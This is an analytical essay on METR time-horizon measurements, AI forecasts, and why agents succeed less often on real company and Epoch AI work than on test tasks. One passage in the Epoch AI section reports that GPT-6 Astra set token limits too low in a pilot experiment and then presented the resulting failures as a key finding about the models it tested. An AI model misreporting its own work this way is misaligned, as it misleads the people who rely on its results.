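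To see how much the distinction could matter, suppose that spending per attempt rises tenfold in a year, and that each tenfold rise triples the horizon. If the measured horizon grows tenfold that year, it would have grown only 3.3-fold at constant spending. The doubling time would be seven months instead of 3.6, the same as the old trend. (These rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would require running old and new models at several budgets on the same tasks.)

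Companies couldn't raise spending tenfold every year for long, since a $10 attempt would cost $100,000 after four years. But for now, AI is much cheaper than people on the tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated the gotree program for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $6,000 to $51,000 at $75 an hour.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have used horizons to predict far more than test results. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a rapid path to AI that surpasses people at everything, and relies partly on an accelerating horizon. Witkin quotes its publisher, the AI Futures Project, calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's later model, which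 a METR researcher made to estimate when AI will do nearly all AI research.

Some early forecasts overestimated how fast horizons would grow. The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdko called it strong evidence against the curve, since horizons would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. ryan_greenblatt had also seen fairly strong arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

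In January 2026, Cotra made the opposite mistake and forecast too low, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra went higher in case the recent speed-up was real. After Opus 4.6's results, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

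The choice of doubling time accounts for most of the difference between such forecasts. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the horizon 13 months later would be:

| Assumed doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023, TH1.1) | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024, TH1.1) | 111 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, reported in November, is well above Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. It almost exactly matches the trend since 2023, which METR published two weeks after the January forecast. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate comes from a new suite and the uncertainty on any one model is large. The March guess also assumed tasks like those in the old suite, and a model that METR hasn't measured may have a longer horizon.

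Longer-range forecasters also have to choose a horizon at which AI would transform research or the economy. Lewis reports that the AI Futures Project extrapolates 80% horizons out to between 3 and 125 years. The ends of that range are 5.4 doublings apart, or about a year and a half at the current pace. Lewis's objection to the scale affects the choice of threshold but not the arithmetic, because the trend doesn't show what an AI with a three-year horizon could do outside METR's tasks.

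*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. For the same models, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both. Much of this gap may come from the difference between test tasks and a company's own projects, so the comparison isn't a fair test of how well the forecasts predicted METR's chart. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied, and a constant gap between the two kinds of task wouldn't explain the slower growth.

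## From test tasks to real work

Work inside a company is usually harder for an agent than a test task of the same length, because test designers remove much of what makes work difficult. Suppose a manager asks an engineer to speed up a weekly sales report that takes two hours to run. One slow step looks pointless, but the finance team relies on it. The best fix would change another team's database, so the engineer needs that team's agreement. The manager hasn't said how fast the report has to be, or whether it can leave anything out. The next maintainer also has to be able to understand the code.

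A test version of this job would give the agent the script, some sample data, and an instruction to get the running time below ten minutes without changing the output. A program would check the output and the time. An agent that passed this test every time could still let the manager down on the real job, for example by changing the other team's database without asking.

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which METR's original tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended aims or value judgements. None of the tasks involves other people or other AI agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource. Few heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made human timings more expensive. The agent's surroundings usually change only when the agent changes them, whereas an engineer's colleagues keep editing the same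 code.

### Messiness

To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the agent had no way to check its answer, and whether it had to coordinate with others in real time. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied to each task longer than a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

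Each extra point lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. For an agent with a 50% chance of success, making the task 46% longer would have about the same effect, at METR's average slope. If the relation stayed linear, a research paper with a score of 9 would have a success rate 47 points lower than a typical test task of the same length, so a 50% chance would become 3%. METR's original suite can't be used to check this, because none of its tasks scores above 8.

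However, messiness didn't slow progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points on both the cleaner and the messier tasks. This is good evidence that moderate messiness shortens horizons without changing their doubling time, but weaker evidence about most jobs, because even the messier tasks in the suite were fairly clean.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so they probably overestimated the effect of messiness in general. Later models may struggle with different things.

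Mess that slows people down can even help an AI. In one task, the solver searches a folder of documents for a fact in the "AR report". Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped mentioning the report. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report's real name was slightly different, and then guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

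### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring can count a result as a success when it isn't good enough to use as it stands. In August 2025, METR compared automatic with human scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed some of the solutions by hand, looking for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and code that would be hard to maintain. None of the four test-passing solutions they reviewed was good enough to add to the project without further work.

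Four solutions are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if half of all passing solutions were acceptable, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in 16. On LessWrong, METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

A larger METR study in March 2026 gave a better estimate. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed human-written solutions, and METR used those reviews to correct for inconsistency in their decisions. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Some rejected solutions were badly written, but others broke unrelated code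 or didn't properly fix the issue, so the tests had missed functional faults too.

A stricter standard can shorten a horizon considerably. If an agent passes the tests on half of its attempts at tasks of some length, a 24-point gap means that maintainers accept only 26%. At METR's average slope, tasks would have to be a little over three times shorter for maintainers to accept half of the results. (This assumes that the stricter standard lowers the odds of success by the same factor at every length.)

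This probably overstates the problem for an employer. The agents came from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. METR doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on what the models could do. There was also some evidence, though weaker, that solutions had improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, which would mean the tests overstate the pace of progress.

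Test designers can't easily replace maintainers with other reviewers. When METR had people grade solutions to issues from its own code, the maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.91, while the contractors' grades correlated with each other at only 0.5 to 0.6. People who know a project largely agree on what is good enough for it, but outsiders may not know that standard.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

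AI companies can avoid artificial tasks by studying what their own staff ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a member of its research organisation worked. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents finished without help 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

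The success rate varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this difference would correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon at METR's average slope. A research manager would therefore learn more from the rate for a particular kind of work than from the overall rate of 46%.

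These human hours are estimates, since nobody times a researcher on a task an agent has already done. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions by whether they had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. The calculation left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably favours work that is easy to check. If a researcher asks an agent which of two ideas is more promising, the session may have no clear success or failure to record.

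An agent's success rate also depends on whether it gets credit for work it did with help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help. The difference between assisted and unassisted success helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks done under human direction, so such a system may still need frequent correction.

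The rise from 23% to 46% on OpenAI's tasks suggests progress at about the rate METR measures. If success falls with task length as steeply on these tasks as on METR's, the rise corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the time horizon in about seven months. That is one doubling every four months, compared with METR's 3.6 months.

### Changes in what people delegate

The trend in a workplace success rate depends on how people's requests change as well as on how the models change. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. The table shows how this could hide some of the agents' improvement. The totals are OpenAI's, but the other figures are invented.

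| Tasks of two to four hours | Share of requests in March | Success in March | Share of requests in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Difficult | 10% | 5% | 50% | 32% |
| All | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

If researchers had kept making the same requests as in March, the October success rate would have been 57% instead of 46%, and the horizon would have doubled every 2.8 months instead of every four.

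The bias can also go the other way. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well, write better instructions, and stop asking for things that never work. The success rate then rises even if the model stays the same.

Both changes were probably happening at OpenAI. Its September report notes that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, but also using agents much more to monitor training runs, a task agents do especially well. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove either bias, since a two-hour request can be routine or difficult. OpenAI could remove most of the bias by saving a sample of old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and running each new model on them.

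### Naam's comparison

Naam uses workplace figures like these to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do. Google's figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the technical summary published with that model. Naam calculated the factors of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% horizon expected on METR's tasks, then dividing that horizon by the company's workplace horizon.

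A second version uses the most capable model available on September 1, whichever company made it. This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace 80% horizon | 12 min | 9 min |
| Extrapolated horizon of the company's own model | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
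| Extrapolated horizon of the best model on September 1 | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

(The middle row assumes that Naam used the same workplace figures in both versions.)

Naam's essay lists three objections from readers. One is that the index may be a poor basis for the conversion. A poor index can't be the main cause of the gap, because a direct measurement gives a similar result. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, and METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon should therefore be 4 to 10 hours, which is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

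Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could explain why the best model's extrapolated horizon is about four times those of OpenAI's and Google's own models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own workplace. Anthropic also wasn't far ahead on public models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the index in October, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

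Anthropic's agents might still do much better on its own projects, but outsiders can't check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam's figures therefore describe two companies and may not hold for a third.

The most serious objection concerns impossible tasks. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible for such reasons, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ becomes

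$$p = (1-u)\,\sigma\left(b \cdot \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon on the tasks that are possible. Even a few impossible tasks greatly shorten an 80% horizon. At METR's average slope of 0.6, the effect is:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
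| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% | No 80% horizon at any length | 1.8 |

If 19% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, that alone would nearly explain Naam's factor of 33. METR removes impossible tasks from its suite when it finds them, but a company's records include every request its staff make.

But impossible tasks explain much less of the gap between 50% horizons. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about 18 times shorter than GPT-6 Astra's on METR's tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 91% of tasks that take just under three hours. For impossible tasks to reduce this to 46%, they would have to make up about half of all tasks of that length. If they were equally common among shorter tasks, OpenAI's agents would fail at least half of those too, and so couldn't have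 an 80% horizon.

Differences in how human hours are counted may also explain much of the gap. METR's times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on small issues in METR's own code. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If those estimates assume researchers who already know the code, a task OpenAI puts at 12 minutes might take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. That would reduce the factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The adjustment is smaller for tasks of two or three hours, since newcomers have to learn the code only once. Much of the 18-fold gap at the 50% level would remain, and the most likely reasons are messier tasks and stricter standards.

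Naam is therefore right that nobody should expect an agent with a 40-hour horizon to complete half of a company's week-long projects. METR's chart can still be accurate for the tasks it covers.

The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, which Naam also cites, is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because an 80% horizon can change for reasons unrelated to ability. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 19% to 19.5% because researchers made slightly vaguer requests, the 80% horizon would fall by more than half, cancelling a doubling in ability. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is less sensitive to such changes, and it doubled between March and the November report.

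### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where the people who set the tasks also know what a good result looks like. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe collecting tasks that Epoch staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards they apply to employees. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round used six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

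Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. A model can score fairly high without producing any acceptable results. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90% per requirement, it would still succeed only 12% of the time, and it would need nearly 97% to succeed half the time. If real requirements behave at all like this, scores can rise for a long time before models can take over any tasks, and then many tasks may become possible within a short period.

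The missing requirements were also often the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgement, as in METR's tests.

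Newer models didn't change the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Part of this result comes from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always show AI falling short. To measure how much of its work AI can take over, Epoch AI would have to keep counting the tasks it has already automated.

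### How much time a better model saves

A model can be valuable long before it can finish a job alone, because people can use it for parts of their work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study of this benefit, in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

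The ratio between the two models' horizons is probably similar to the ratio between their speed-ups. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and Fable 5 came out four months later. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model released then would have a horizon about 2.2 times as long, or roughly 26 hours. But the two ratios may not stay close, because the horizon measures how long a task the AI can do alone, while the speed-up depends on how much of a person's time the AI can save.

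Suppose someone working with Opus 4.6 spends three of the eight hours deciding what to try and checking the results, and five correcting the AI's mistakes. If Fable 5 reduces the five hours to 1.4, the total falls to 4.4, as in the pilot. If a model made no mistakes, the person would still spend three hours deciding and checking, so the work could not go more than 2.7 times faster, however long the model's horizon became.

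The speed-up also depends on how quickly results improve with time. If the participants with Opus 4.6 made very little progress after the first four hours, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would appear to save several hours. Nearly flat success curves exaggerate growth in time horizons in the same way.

METR's pilot covered only one task, which had a clear goal and let participants measure the running time after every change. METR's original suite contains an eight-hour task with nearly the same description. On a messier project, people would spend a larger share of their time working out what to do and consulting colleagues, so the same change of model would probably save a smaller share of the total.
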